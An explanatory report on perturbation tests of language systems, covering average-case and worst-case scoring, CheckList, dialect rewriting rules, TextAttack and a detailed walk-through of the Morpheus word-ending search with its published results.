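# Rule-based and model-based text perturbation as tests of language systems: Morpheus, BERT-Attack and Polyjuice

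## What is a perturbation test, and what are the average case and the worst case?

A perturbation test measures how reliable a language system is by changing its input text in a controlled way and checking whether its answers are still correct. The system may classify reviews as positive or negative, answer questions about a passage, translate, or grade essays. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds such systems, use these tests alongside accuracy on held-out data, an older and more common measure.

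To measure held-out accuracy, a developer takes a collection of texts with known correct answers, trains the system on most of them and counts its correct answers on the rest. Because both parts come from the same source, the score indicates how well the system will do for people who write like the collection's writers, and many users do not. *Beyond Accuracy*, which presents a testing method called CheckList, warns that held-out accuracy often overestimates how well NLP models perform. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations*, point out that two-thirds of the world's English speakers, more than 700 million people, speak it as a second language and often vary the endings of words. Deployed systems also receive typing mistakes and characters that scanning software has misread, as *How Perturbations Propagate*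 (2026) notes. If such texts make up one per cent of the held-out data, a system can fail on all of them and still score 99%.

Larger models still have this problem. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, by roughly 2%.

One remedy is to collect new test texts from other groups of writers. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems*, call such datasets the gold standard but object that they are expensive and usually differ from the training data in several ways at once. When accuracy falls on a new dataset, the tester cannot easily tell whether spelling, grammar or subject matter is the cause. A perturbation test instead changes one thing in a text that the system already handles.

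### The parts of a test

Take the sentence "It is great for kids", which Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, use as their running example, and a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. The classifier is the target model, meaning the system under test, and the correct label is "positive". A tester might write three altered versions:

- "It are great for kid", with different word forms;
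- "It is wonderful for kids", with a substituted word;
- "It is not great for kids", with a negation.

Each change to the source sentence is a perturbation. The sentence's candidate set contains the altered versions that a test may choose from, and the generator is the rules or the model that produced them.

The three changes lie on different dimensions. A dimension is a way in which real language varies, such as spelling, grammar or dialect. In their 2021 paper, Tan and colleagues recommend that testers choose dimensions narrow enough to produce examples from, such as "gender pronouns" rather than "gender", which is too vague.

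For the first two versions, the tester can reuse the label "positive" by assuming that the change left the correct answer alone. This invariance assumption makes large automatic tests practical because nobody has to relabel the altered texts. It fails for the third version, "It is not great for kids", which is a counterfactual, a small and meaningful rewrite whose correct answer may or may not change. Somebody has to decide the right label for it. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which presents a broad benchmark for language models, separates tests of invariance from tests of equivariance, in which the answer ought to change along with the text. It describes general procedures for equivariance tests as challenging to specify, since each altered text needs its own target answer.

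Whether to expect invariance depends on the task as well as the change. Tan and colleagues discuss automatic essay scoring in Singapore, where much of the population does not speak English at home. A wrong verb ending should not affect the mark if the system grades a history essay for its content, but it should lower the mark if the system grades grammar. In the second case, a test that assumed invariance would count the correct lower mark as an error.

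A test also needs valid candidates, which are texts that are acceptable language, at least for some real group of writers, and still have the correct answer that the test assigns to them. Romanou and colleagues apply a task-based criterion: the expected answer must stay the same and the text must keep the information needed to reach it. Other researchers set a numerical limit on how far a candidate may be from its source, so the choice of distance measure matters. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that robustness has no formal definition until the tester has fixed the class of admissible perturbations. If the tester measures distance between embeddings (lists of numbers a model uses to represent meaning), the robustness estimate will vary with the embedding model, especially in specialised subject areas.

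### What the tester can observe

Most tests in this field assume black-box access. The tester can send texts to the target model and read its outputs, sometimes with scores, but cannot see its parameters or gradients (the derivatives that show how a small change in the input would change the output). Tan and colleagues favour this assumption because the same test then works on many systems, and an auditor can build it without the development team. They also want regulators to keep their tests hidden from developers, who might otherwise tune their systems to pass them.

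Black-box access comes in degrees. At the least, the tester gets only the final label or text. A more generous interface also returns logits, the raw scores that a model gives to the possible answers before it turns them into probabilities. With logits $o_k$ for the possible answers $k$, the usual conversion and the usual loss for a correct answer $y$ are

$$p_y = \frac{e^{o_y}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y .$$

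The loss measures how wrong the model is. It is near zero when the model gives the correct answer almost all the probability, and it grows as that probability shrinks. Suppose the classifier correctly labels "It is great for kids" as "positive", with a logit of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". The probability of "positive" is then 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If an altered version lowers the first logit to 0.5, the probability falls to 0.62 and the loss rises to 0.47, but the accuracy is unchanged because the label is still "positive". A tester who can read the logits can see that this change pushed the model towards an error and can build on it, while a tester who sees only the labels can't detect the effect until the label changes.

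Two of the tools in this report depend on that signal. Morpheus (Tan and colleagues, 2020) changes word endings and looks for endings that increase the loss. It needs at most the logits, and can use a task's own evaluation score when it cannot compute the loss. BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) replaces words and tracks the logit of the correct label.

BERT-Attack takes its replacement words from a masked language model. Developers train such a model, of which Google's BERT is the best-known example, by hiding words in ordinary text and having the model predict them from the words on both sides. The trained model can then suggest words that fit a given context, but those words may change the meaning. Li and colleagues note that if the last word of "I like the cat" is hidden, "dog" is as fluent a guess as "cat".

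### From candidates to a score

Tan and colleagues' 2021 paper describes a general reliability test as one step in a six-step process called DOCTOR. The test takes a dimension $d$, a target model $M$, a set $X$ of source texts, a desired answer $y'$ for each text, and a scoring function $S$ that is higher when the output is better. If the tester assumes invariance, $y'$ is the original label.

1. Take a source text $x$ and sample a candidate set $C_x$ that varies along the dimension $d$.
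2. Run the target model on every candidate $c$ and compute the score $S(y', M(c))$.
3. For an average-case test, take the mean of these scores and keep all the candidates as examples. For a worst-case test, take the lowest score and keep the candidate that produced it.
4. Repeat for every source text, add up the results and divide by the number of source texts.

Written as formulas, the two results are

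$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \frac{1}{|C_x|}\sum_{c \in C_x} S(y', M(c))$$

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \min_{c \in C_x} S(y', M(c)).$$

An average-case test estimates a system's expected performance under one kind of variation. A worst-case test searches for the variation on which the system performs worst. If the search finds it, the result is a lower bound on the system's performance.

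This example shows how far the average case and the worst case can differ. Texts A and B have four variants each. The target model scores 1, 1, 1 and 0 on the variants of A, and 1 on every variant of B.

| | Variant scores | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Text B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test result | | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The same eight answers give an average-case score of 0.875 and a worst-case score of 0.5. Tan and colleagues recommend that testers set the pass mark for worst-case performance as a relative difference between the two scores. They give no formula, but dividing by the average-case score is the natural reading, and here it yields

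$$\delta = \frac{R_{\text{avg}} - R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{avg}}} = \frac{0.875 - 0.5}{0.875} \approx 43\%.$$

Anyone reporting such a number needs to state the denominator. The Morpheus paper uses a relative decrease of the same form but divides by the score on the unaltered texts. If the model originally answered A and B correctly, that measure gives 50%.

A worst-case test requires only a list of the changes that can occur, but an average-case test must also reflect how often they occur, which is why Tan and colleagues stress the need for data that match real usage. The plain mean gives each sampled variant of text A a weight of one quarter. If only one user in a hundred would write the variant that fails, the expected score on A is 0.99, and the reported 0.75 is far too low. If a generator samples changes evenly because that is easy to program, the average over its output may have little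 to do with the average over what users write.

Worst-case scores have a different weakness, which is that they depend on the size of the candidate set. Adding candidates can lower the minimum but never raise it. If a model fails on each variant independently with a probability of 10%, its average-case score is about 0.9 whatever the number of variants, but its worst-case score is about 0.66 with four variants per text and about 0.12 with twenty. The worst-case scores of two systems are therefore comparable only if both are tested on the same number of candidates per text.

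Papers also differ in when they take the minimum. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* applies a given set of transformations to each text and keeps the worst result for that text, as in the formula above. It does not use an adaptive search, which would have needed too many queries to the model. Romanou and colleagues average over the texts first, then report the drop from the clean score to the score for the lowest-scoring type of perturbation within a group. The order can change the result. Suppose text B fails on its first variant instead of passing them all, and each position in the list stands for one type of change. Text A then scores 1, 1, 1, 0 and text B scores 0, 1, 1, 1. The model fails on at least one variant of each text, so the worst case per text is 0. No single type of change makes it fail on more than half the texts, so the worst case per type is 0.5. The worst case per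 type shows which kind of noise does the most harm overall, but it can hide the fact that the model fails on some variant of nearly every text.

### Generators and selection rules

A tester uses a selection rule to turn the candidate texts into a score, and can choose that rule independently of the generator. Wu and colleagues built Polyjuice on this separation. The tool generates a varied pool of counterfactuals, and the user then selects the ones that suit their purpose, such as evaluation, training or explaining a prediction.

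An experiment in the Morpheus paper shows how much the selection rule matters when the generator stays the same. Tan and colleagues tested a BERT model trained to answer questions on SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. They scored it by F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The model scored 81.19 on the unaltered answerable questions. When the researchers gave every eligible word a random ending, the score fell to 74.13, a loss of about 9% of the clean score. When Morpheus chose among the endings, it fell to 57.47, a loss of about 29%. The random version is in effect an average-case test, because one random candidate per text, averaged over thousands of texts, estimates the mean over all the candidates. Heavier editing probably doesn't explain the difference, since Morpheus keeps a new ending only where it increases the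 loss and stops once the model has failed completely.

*How Perturbations Propagate* applies the same kind of control to a different attack. It compares word changes chosen by an optimiser with random substitutions at the same positions.

Two kinds of generator and two selection rules make four combinations. Tan and colleagues (2021) name examples of three of them.

| | Average case: take the mean | Worst case: take the minimum |
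|---|---|---|
| Rules generate the candidates | Random typos and similar changes | Morpheus |
| A model generates the candidates | Polyjuice | BERT-Attack |

The paper gives no example that combines rules with averaging, but the combination is common. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024), which describes an evaluation library, introduces typos and other meaning-preserving changes and reports how much the model's performance changes. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) scrambles, randomises or deletes 10% of the characters in each word, or capitalises the whole prompt, and reports the change in average accuracy. Capitalisation lowers a conventional model's accuracy three times as much as it lowers the accuracy of the paper's proposed design.

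The table records how people have used the tools, but a tool can fit in more than one cell. The random endings in the Morpheus experiment belong in the upper left cell, although they come from the generator in the upper right. Polyjuice could move to the right-hand column, since Wu and colleagues mention adversarial attacks as a possible use, though one that may need stricter filtering. Even for its current use in the left-hand column, people have to label many Polyjuice sentences before anyone can compute a mean, because their correct answers differ from those of their source sentences.

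BERT-Attack fits poorly in its cell for another reason. Tan and colleagues cite it as an example of a worst-case test, but they also argue in the same paper that attacks based on language models are less useful for testing a single dimension, because they often change a text along several dimensions at once. Such an attack may show what a malicious user could achieve, but it is less informative about how the system will behave when a speaker of a particular dialect uses it. A worst-case score is of little use for that purpose until the tester can identify which kind of variation it is the worst case of.

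### The four parts of an attack

Researchers usually call a worst-case search an adversarial attack, even when they have no attacker in mind. Attacks differ in many details, but *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a software library that builds every attack from four interchangeable parts.

- The goal function decides from the target model's output whether the attack has succeeded. For a classifier the usual goal is any wrong label. For a translation system it can be a low BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.
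- The constraints decide which altered texts are admissible. They may limit the number of changed words, require the same part of speech or demand a minimum similarity of meaning.
- The transformation proposes changes, such as synonyms from a thesaurus, swapped characters or the predictions of a masked language model.
- The search method decides which of the proposed changes to try on the target model, in what order, and which to keep.

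One example in the paper is a review that praises a "perfect performance by the actor". The transformation proposes words close in meaning to "perfect", the constraints remove those whose meaning is too different or that do not fit the grammar, and the search method tries the rest on a BERT-based classifier. When "spotless" replaces "perfect", the classifier labels the review negative with a reported confidence of 100%, which the goal function counts as a success.

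The library's version of BERT-Attack tries to make the target model produce any wrong label, using replacement words drawn from BERT. It starts with the words that most influence the target model's decision, limits how many words it changes, and uses a separate model to check the similarity of the whole sentence. The library's version of Morpheus swaps word endings to minimize the BLEU score. Its search is greedy, taking the best available change at each step without looking ahead. This version covers only the translation half of the original work, which also attacked question-answering systems using their loss.

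The four parts subdivide the generator and the selection rule. The transformation and the constraints determine the set of candidates, and the goal function and the search method select from it. A tester who drops the search and instead samples from the changes that satisfy the constraints has an average-case generator. Morris and colleagues reuse the parts in much this way to produce more training data.

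The division also helps in interpreting the attack success rate, the number that most attack papers report first. This is the share of correctly answered inputs for which the search finds an altered version that the target model gets wrong. In the example of texts A and B, if the model answered both originals correctly, an attack that finds the one failing variant has a success rate of 50%. The documentation of TextAttack, which now lists 24 ready-made attacks, advises against comparing them directly because their constraints differ. A higher success rate can come from a better search or transformation, or from looser constraints that let more doubtful sentences through.

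## What can simple rules test without searching for failures?

The simplest perturbation tests use no search method. A programmer writes a rule, such as "swap two neighbouring letters", and a script applies it at random or wherever it fits, runs the target model on the altered texts and counts the errors. The model's answers don't affect which texts come next, so the tester needs only the model's final labels and can prepare the whole test in advance. The random word endings in the Morpheus experiment were a test of this kind.

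### Four families of rules

The table applies one rule from each of four common families to the sentence "Sharon says it is great for kids".

| Family | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Character noise and typing errors | Swap two neighbouring letters | Sharon says it is graet for kids |
| Templates | Replace the name | Erin says it is great for kids |
| Grammar and dialect | Use the bare verb after "he" or "she" or a name | Sharon say it is great for kids |
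| Scanning errors | Replace letters with others of similar shape | Sharon says lt is qreat for kids |

Character noise is the easiest to program, although a rule for wrong keys must be based on the keyboard layout. The generator in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) uses each language's layout. People judged whether its typos looked real, and both small and large language models lost accuracy on them. Scanning errors come from similar letter shapes, as when software reads "rn" as "m". A keyboard rule rarely produces these errors, so a company whose customers send in scanned forms needs a separate list of misreadings, preferably from its own scanner.

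A template is a sentence with slots, such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". With three negations, four verbs and five things, a script can produce 60 sentences. Testers also swap words in existing texts using lists of names, places or neutral words.

Dialect rules take more linguistic work. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) contains 189 rules for 50 varieties of English, based on a catalogue of grammatical features that linguists had documented. Each rule uses a parser to find a grammatical pattern and then rewrites it. For example, one rule produces a passive found in Colloquial Singapore English by placing "give" after the subject, followed by the person who acts and the bare verb, so "The cake was eaten by Sharon" becomes "The cake give Sharon eat".

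Native speakers checked the output. Of the 92 rules with enough examples to judge, 74 were more than 95% accurate and none fell below 81%. Whole questions were less accurate because one question can contain several changes. If four independent changes each have a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 81%. The speakers accepted 82.7% of the transformed questions in Chicano English and 66.1% of those in Indian English, which has more distinctive features.

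### CheckList's three types of test

*Beyond Accuracy* presents CheckList, a method that arranges such rules in a grid. The rows are capabilities a system should have, such as handling negation, names or typos, and the columns are three types of test.

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple texts with known labels. A sentiment classifier should not label "The food is not poor" as negative.
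- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the prediction alone, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes a change whose effect has a known direction. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its score more positive.

Invariance and directional tests need no labelled data because they compare a model's predictions with one another. They therefore measure consistency rather than correctness. For example, a classifier that gives a tweet the same wrong label before and after a name swap passes the invariance test.

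In November 2019 the researchers tested three commercial sentiment services and two research models, BERT and its successor RoBERTa, which they had trained further on film reviews. In the invariance tests they counted a result as a failure only if the label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. Some of the failure rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
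|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance: swap two letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Invariance: change a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Invariance: change a location | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Functionality: "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Functionality: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

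These numbers are old and don't measure the same companies' current products. Even at the time, a rate of 100% meant that a service mishandled one construction, not that it failed its customers at that rate. But the tests did expose failures that held-out accuracy had hidden. BERT and RoBERTa were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate on the film-review sentences containing a negation, yet both failed several of the simple negation tests.

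Because a template holds everything except the substituted words fixed, a model's failures are easy to interpret without inspecting its parameters. The researchers gave a BERT model trained for reading comprehension texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When they swapped the male and female names, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", it wrongly picked the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%.

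Templates also make testing quick. In a two-hour study with 18 practitioners, those who worked unaided wrote an average of 5.8 tests with about 7 sentences each, and found 2.2 bugs that they rated as worth fixing. Those given CheckList's list of capabilities and its templates wrote 13.5 tests with about 198 sentences each, and found 6.2 such bugs. Microsoft's service had already been through many rounds of testing, but its team found new bugs using CheckList in a session of about five hours. But Ji, Feng and colleagues (2023) object in *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications* that users must check CheckList's templates by hand.

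### Errors made by rules and errors made by people

A rule that is easy to write may not produce the errors that people make. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, compared rule-generated errors with human ones, using systems that translated transcripts of TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. Their rules swapped two inner letters of a word, scrambled its inner letters, scrambled all its letters, or replaced one letter with a neighbour on the keyboard.

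For natural errors, they collected misspellings from Wikipedia's edit histories and from texts by language learners. They then replaced every word in the talks that had a recorded misspelling with that misspelling, choosing evenly if there were several. The table gives the BLEU scores for German, where higher is better.

| System | Clean | Two letters swapped | Wrong key | All letters scrambled | Natural errors |
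|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 | 14.02 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 10.68 |

Natural errors look milder in the table, but the keyboard rule altered every word and the recorded misspellings covered only about 40% of the words in the German test set. The table therefore can't separate the effect of the kind of error from the effect of the number of errors. It also doesn't show what users of these systems would have experienced, since few people misspell 40% of their words.

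The training experiments are better evidence that these artificial errors differ in kind from natural ones. After training on a mixture of scrambled words and wrong keys, charCNN scored 31.23 on German text with wrong keys but only 15.59 on text with natural errors, barely above its 14.02 without this training. Training on natural errors raised the score on natural errors to 34.59, though part of this gain may come from the same misspellings appearing in both the training and test data.

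Belinkov and Bisk also examined about 40 of the German errors by hand. About 34% followed the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% left out a letter. None of their four rules was designed to produce either kind. However, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that, on the same benchmark, training on synthetic noise made a system significantly more robust to text with many natural misspellings. Rule-made noise can therefore stand in for real errors to some extent, but a tester has to check this for each set of rules.

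### When is the score a true average?

A mean score becomes a true average once the tester weights each variation by its real frequency, provided that the rules produce the forms that users write. Let $w_k$ be the share of users' texts that contain variation $k$, with unaltered text as one of the categories, and let $a_k$ be the model's accuracy on such texts. If each text falls into exactly one category, the expected accuracy is

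$$R_{\text{users}} = \sum_k w_k a_k , \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1 .$$

Suppose a company examines 1,000 messages from its customers and finds that 200 contain one typing error each. Of these, 150 have a missing letter, 40 have two swapped letters and 10 have a letter typed with the wrong key. The company then tests two models on each type of error.

| Type of error | Share of errors | Accuracy of model 1 | Accuracy of model 2 |
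|---|---|---|---|
| Missing letter | 75% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Swapped letters | 20% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Wrong key | 5% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Average, all types equally often | | 0.733 | 0.817 |
| Average, observed shares | | 0.845 | 0.775 |

If a script applies the three rules equally often, model 1 scores 0.733. Weighting the same answers by the observed frequencies raises its score to 0.845. The weighting also reverses the order of the two models, so a company that relied on the uniform average would choose the worse one for its customers. If model 1 scores 0.95 on the 800 clean messages, its expected accuracy over all the messages is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.845, or about 0.93.

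These weights describe one group of users. Another group might type on small screens and make 80% of their errors by hitting the wrong key, with the rest divided evenly among the other types. Model 1's accuracy on their misspelt messages would be 0.64, so the uniform average of 0.733 would be too high instead of too low. A single figure for "robustness to typos" can hide that difference, so a tester should report accuracy for each type of error along with the weights.

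### Getting the frequencies right

The share of words a script alters can differ from the rate set in it. In the 2019 translation experiments, the share was lower than the set probability because some words had no recorded misspelling. Testers therefore need to count the changes in the finished texts.

Ziems and colleagues tried to make their dialect rules reflect how often each feature occurs. A rule applies at every opportunity if the feature is obligatory in the dialect, 60% of the time if it is neither pervasive nor rare, and 30% of the time if it is rare. These rates are rough conversions of linguists' categories rather than counts from speech or writing.

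To check the results, the researchers asked native speakers to correct or remove the faulty changes in a set of questions about short passages. A BERT model scored 77.2 on the questions in standard American English, 70.8 on the rule-made Indian English and 72.3 on the corrected version. The rules overstated the loss by about 30%, at 6.4 points instead of 4.9. Ziems and colleagues suspect that their rules add more dialect features than some speakers use. For Chicano English, the rule-made and corrected versions gave nearly the same score. Because the speakers started from the rules' output, this check can reveal wrong or excessive changes, but not features that an Indian writer would have used and the rules lack.

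The later *DialectLLM* (2026) loosens the rules by prompting a language model to apply a dialect rule where it sounds natural, rather than in every possible place. This may give more plausible sentences, but how often the rule is applied then depends on the model.

Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, compared rule-made Korean dialect with transcripts of real speakers from five regions. Han used both as training data, not as tests, but the study measures how far the rules fall short of real dialect. Han based the number of changes per sentence on real speech, but the rules could be applied only 22–62% as often as the real forms occur. The forms came from conversation, and the source sentences came from written prose, which had fewer places to use them. In a small trial, asking for colloquial source sentences raised the rate from 39% to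 about 80% of the real one. Applying every rule wherever possible still did not reach the real level of dialect, because the list of forms was too short.

Han's best synthetic training set improved a model's ability to identify a speaker's region 91.2% as much as real data did, but improved its understanding of dialect sentences only 63.7% as much.

A score based on counting known dialect words put the same synthetic data ahead of the real data, at 119.3%. The rules could produce every word on the scoring list. Han then withheld a fifth of the word forms from the rules and scored the models only on those. One such measure fell from 91.8% to 8.1%, while comprehension did not fall. The study covers one base model and has no human evaluation, so its exact percentages may not carry over to other settings. But a developer who trains a system with the same rules that generate the test can raise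 the system's score without making it any better at the forms the rules leave out.

### What the rules miss

A tester can easily run the rules on thousands of texts and give every new version of a system the same test. If accuracy falls, the tester knows which rule caused it. But the test covers only variation that somebody thought of. For example, the dialect rules of Ziems and colleagues deliberately leave out vocabulary and cover only the grammatical forms that linguists have documented.

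The work also has to start again for each language. Ziems and colleagues know of no comparable catalogue for languages other than English. Belinkov and Bisk found that accepting a spell-checker's first suggestion helped Google Translate with French and German errors but made its results on Czech slightly worse, because a misspelt Czech word often has many possible corrections.

Tan and colleagues also question whether anyone could guarantee that speakers of African American English would produce every sentence generated for a dialect test. They argue that CheckList may overestimate reliability, because people write most of its examples and cannot predict which inputs will make a large model fail.

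A small random sample of variants will probably miss damaging changes when they are rare. If one variant in a thousand makes the model fail on a given text, ten random variants have about a 1% chance of including one that does.

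## How does Morpheus find damaging changes of word endings?

Morpheus uses the target model's responses to choose word endings, so it can find damaging combinations that a small random sample would probably miss. Tan and colleagues built it in 2020 to test whether question-answering and translation systems can handle the English written by second-language and dialect speakers.

### Why word endings?

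Inflection is a change in a word's form that marks a grammatical feature, such as tense or number. "Return", "returns", "returned" and "returning" are inflected forms of one verb. Most English inflections are endings, but irregular forms such as "is", "are" and "been" are also inflections.

English speakers vary widely in how they inflect words. The dialect examples in the Morpheus paper include "They seen it" and "The folks was there" from African American Vernacular English, and "He want to see how we talk" from Colloquial Singapore English. Learners often leave endings out. *Language Usage and Second Language Morphosyntax* notes that Mandarin has no direct equivalent of the English past-tense "-ed", the "-ing" ending, the "-s" on verbs or the plural "-s". *Testing the Representational Deficit Hypothesis* cites an experiment in which twelve Chinese adults living in Canada supplied the "-s"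 on verbs in about 28% of the places that required it and the regular past-tense ending in 57%.

Changing inflections also suits an automatic test because it keeps the root word and its position. A reader who sees "the team are schedule to return" can usually work out what the writer meant. A synonym swap replaces the root, so Tan and colleagues expect it to change the meaning more often.

### The search, step by step

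Let $x$ be the source text, $y$ its correct answer and $M$ the target model. The candidate set $C_x$ contains every version of $x$ that differs only in its inflections. Morpheus looks for the version with the highest loss $L$:

$$c^{*} = \arg\max_{c \in C_x} L(y, M(c)).$$

Running the model on every combination of forms would take too long, so Morpheus works through the text one word at a time.

1. Split the text into words and label each word with its part of speech.
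2. Take the first noun, verb or adjective and list its other inflected forms.
3. Put each form into the text in turn, run the target model and compute the loss.
4. Keep the form that raises the loss most. If no form raises it, leave the word alone.
5. Go on to the next eligible word, with the earlier changes still in place.
6. Stop as soon as the model fails completely, which means a score of 0 on the task's own measure.
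7. If the model has not failed by the end of the text, repeat the search on the reversed text.

The paper's main example is the question "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?", which a BERT model correctly answered with "2018". Morpheus changed it to "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", and the model then predicted that the passage contained no answer. The table shows one way the search could reach that sentence, using losses invented for illustration.

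| Word | Other forms to try | Form kept | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | am, are, was, were, be, been, being | are | 0.6 (from 0.2) |
| suspended | none, as an adjective | suspended | 0.6 |
| team | teams | team | 0.6 |
| scheduled | schedule, schedules, scheduling | schedule | 1.1 |
| return | returns, returned, returning | returned | 2.3, and the answer is wrong |

This pass tries 14 altered sentences. Every combination of the same forms would give 8 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 256 versions, including the original. Most English words have fewer than five forms, so the number of queries stays small even for long sentences. But a greedy search can miss a failure that requires two changes together if each does little harm alone.

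Tan and colleagues also tried a faster variant that tests changes to each word separately in the original sentence. It lowered the score of SpanBERT, a relative of BERT, to 74.38 on answerable questions, while the word-by-word search lowered it to 69.47. Carrying earlier changes forward therefore finds more damaging combinations, at least for this model. For the translation model Transformer-big, the difference was slight: 20.85 BLEU with the faster variant and 20.57 with the word-by-word search.

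### What the search assumes

Morpheus needs black-box access to the model and a measure that changes gradually. The tester can use the task's evaluation score instead of the loss, but not every score changes gradually. In question answering, F1 tends to stay at 1 for most altered questions and drop sharply for a few, so it can't guide a greedy search toward early changes that bring the model closer to failure. For translation, Tan and colleagues searched with BLEU and with chrF, which measures overlapping character sequences, and got comparable results without access to logits.

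The search also depends on a tool that lists inflected forms, and the original Morpheus uses one for English. Jayanthi and Pratapa (2021), in *A Study of Morphological Robustness of Neural Machine Translation*, extended the idea to systems that translate other languages into English, covering 11 language pairs. A later team that wanted to attack French found that this extension included only verb forms for the language, and had to add another tool.

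Each new form must belong to the same broad part of speech as the original word. In "There's a jumping duck", "duck" is a noun, so Morpheus may change it to "ducks" but not to "ducked". When the researchers removed this constraint, the question-answering models lost a further 10% of their original scores. They attribute the extra loss to changes in meaning and in the correct answers, so it is weak evidence about the models' robustness.

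Even with the constraint, Morpheus assumes that the correct answer stays the same, but inflections can carry information that changes it. "Who leads the party?" and "Who led the party?" differ only in the form of one verb, but a passage may give a different answer to each. An example from Jayanthi and Pratapa's slides shows a related problem in German. They changed "haben" to "habe" in a sentence meaning "The shootings have not stopped", and the system's translation became "The shootings did not stop, he said". They present this as an excessive reaction to a small change. But German also uses "habe" to mark reported speech, so the added "he said" has some basis in the altered text.

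### How much damage did it do in 2020?

Tan and colleagues attacked question-answering models, which had to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, and translation models, which turned English news into French. Some of the question-answering models were trained on SQuAD 1.1, in which every question has an answer, and others on SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the passage does not answer. For comparison, the researchers also gave every eligible word a random inflection.

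The table gives F1 on answerable questions for the first four models and BLEU for the last two. The final column shows the loss under random inflections divided by the loss under Morpheus.

| Model | Clean | Random | Morpheus | Random loss as share of Morpheus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, SQuAD 1.1 | 78.67 | 74.00 | 53.94 | 19% |
| SpanBERT, SQuAD 1.1 | 91.88 | 91.61 | 82.86 | 3% |
| BERT, SQuAD 1.1 | 93.14 | 90.90 | 82.79 | 22% |
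| SpanBERT, SQuAD 2.0 | 88.52 | 84.88 | 69.47 | 19% |
| ConvS2S, English–French | 40.83 | 27.72 | 17.31 | 56% |
| Transformer-big, English–French | 43.16 | 30.41 | 20.57 | 56% |

These models are old, and their scores are useful mainly for what they show about the method. In question answering, random endings did fairly little harm, and the search caused most of the loss. SpanBERT trained on SQuAD 1.1 lost only 0.27 points to random endings but 9 points under Morpheus, so it would have looked almost immune in a random test. The translation models already lost about 30% of their BLEU score to random endings, so a tester could have found that weakness without a search. The paper reports a 56.25% fall for Transformer-big under Morpheus, but the fall calculated from its scores is 52.3%.

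BiDAF, an older model that represents each word by a fixed list of numbers, lost far more performance than the BERT models. Tan and colleagues suggest that BERT had seen each word form in more contexts because it was trained to predict hidden words. They also found that models trained on SQuAD 2.0 were more fragile than those trained on SQuAD 1.1. The SQuAD 2.0 models can reply "no answer", which gives them an extra way to be wrong, and altered questions often pushed them towards that reply. The researchers think this option leaves less room around each correct answer in the model's internal space, but they did not test this explanation.

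Some translation failures went well beyond awkward phrasing. A sentence about Israeli warplanes striking a Syrian port became a French sentence about Nicolas Sarkozy travelling to the Democratic Republic of the Congo after two changes, "struck" to "strikes" and "Fox News" to "Foxes News". For about 1.4% of the test sentences, Transformer-big repeated the altered English instead of translating it. Few learners would write "Foxes News", but such outputs are clear failures regardless of how realistic the input is.

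### Do the same endings harm other models?

Morpheus adapts its changes to one model, so Tan and colleagues also tested the altered questions on other models. The table compares each model's scores on these questions with its scores on questions with random word endings and on questions altered to attack that model directly. All scores are F1 on answerable questions.

| Model receiving the questions | Clean | Random | Transferred from BiDAF | Transferred from SpanBERT (1.1) | Direct attack |
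|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SQuAD 1.1 | 93.14 | 90.90 | 89.67 | 87.48 | 82.79 |
| BERT, SQuAD 2.0 | 81.19 | 74.13 | 72.21 | 70.05 | 57.47 |
| SpanBERT, SQuAD 2.0 | 88.52 | 84.88 | 81.95 | 77.89 | 69.47 |

On other models, questions made for BiDAF did only about a third of the damage of a direct attack, little more than random endings did. Questions made for SpanBERT did about half. A tester who reuses one model's Morpheus questions on other models will therefore make those models look more robust than they are. A fair comparison requires running the search separately on each model.

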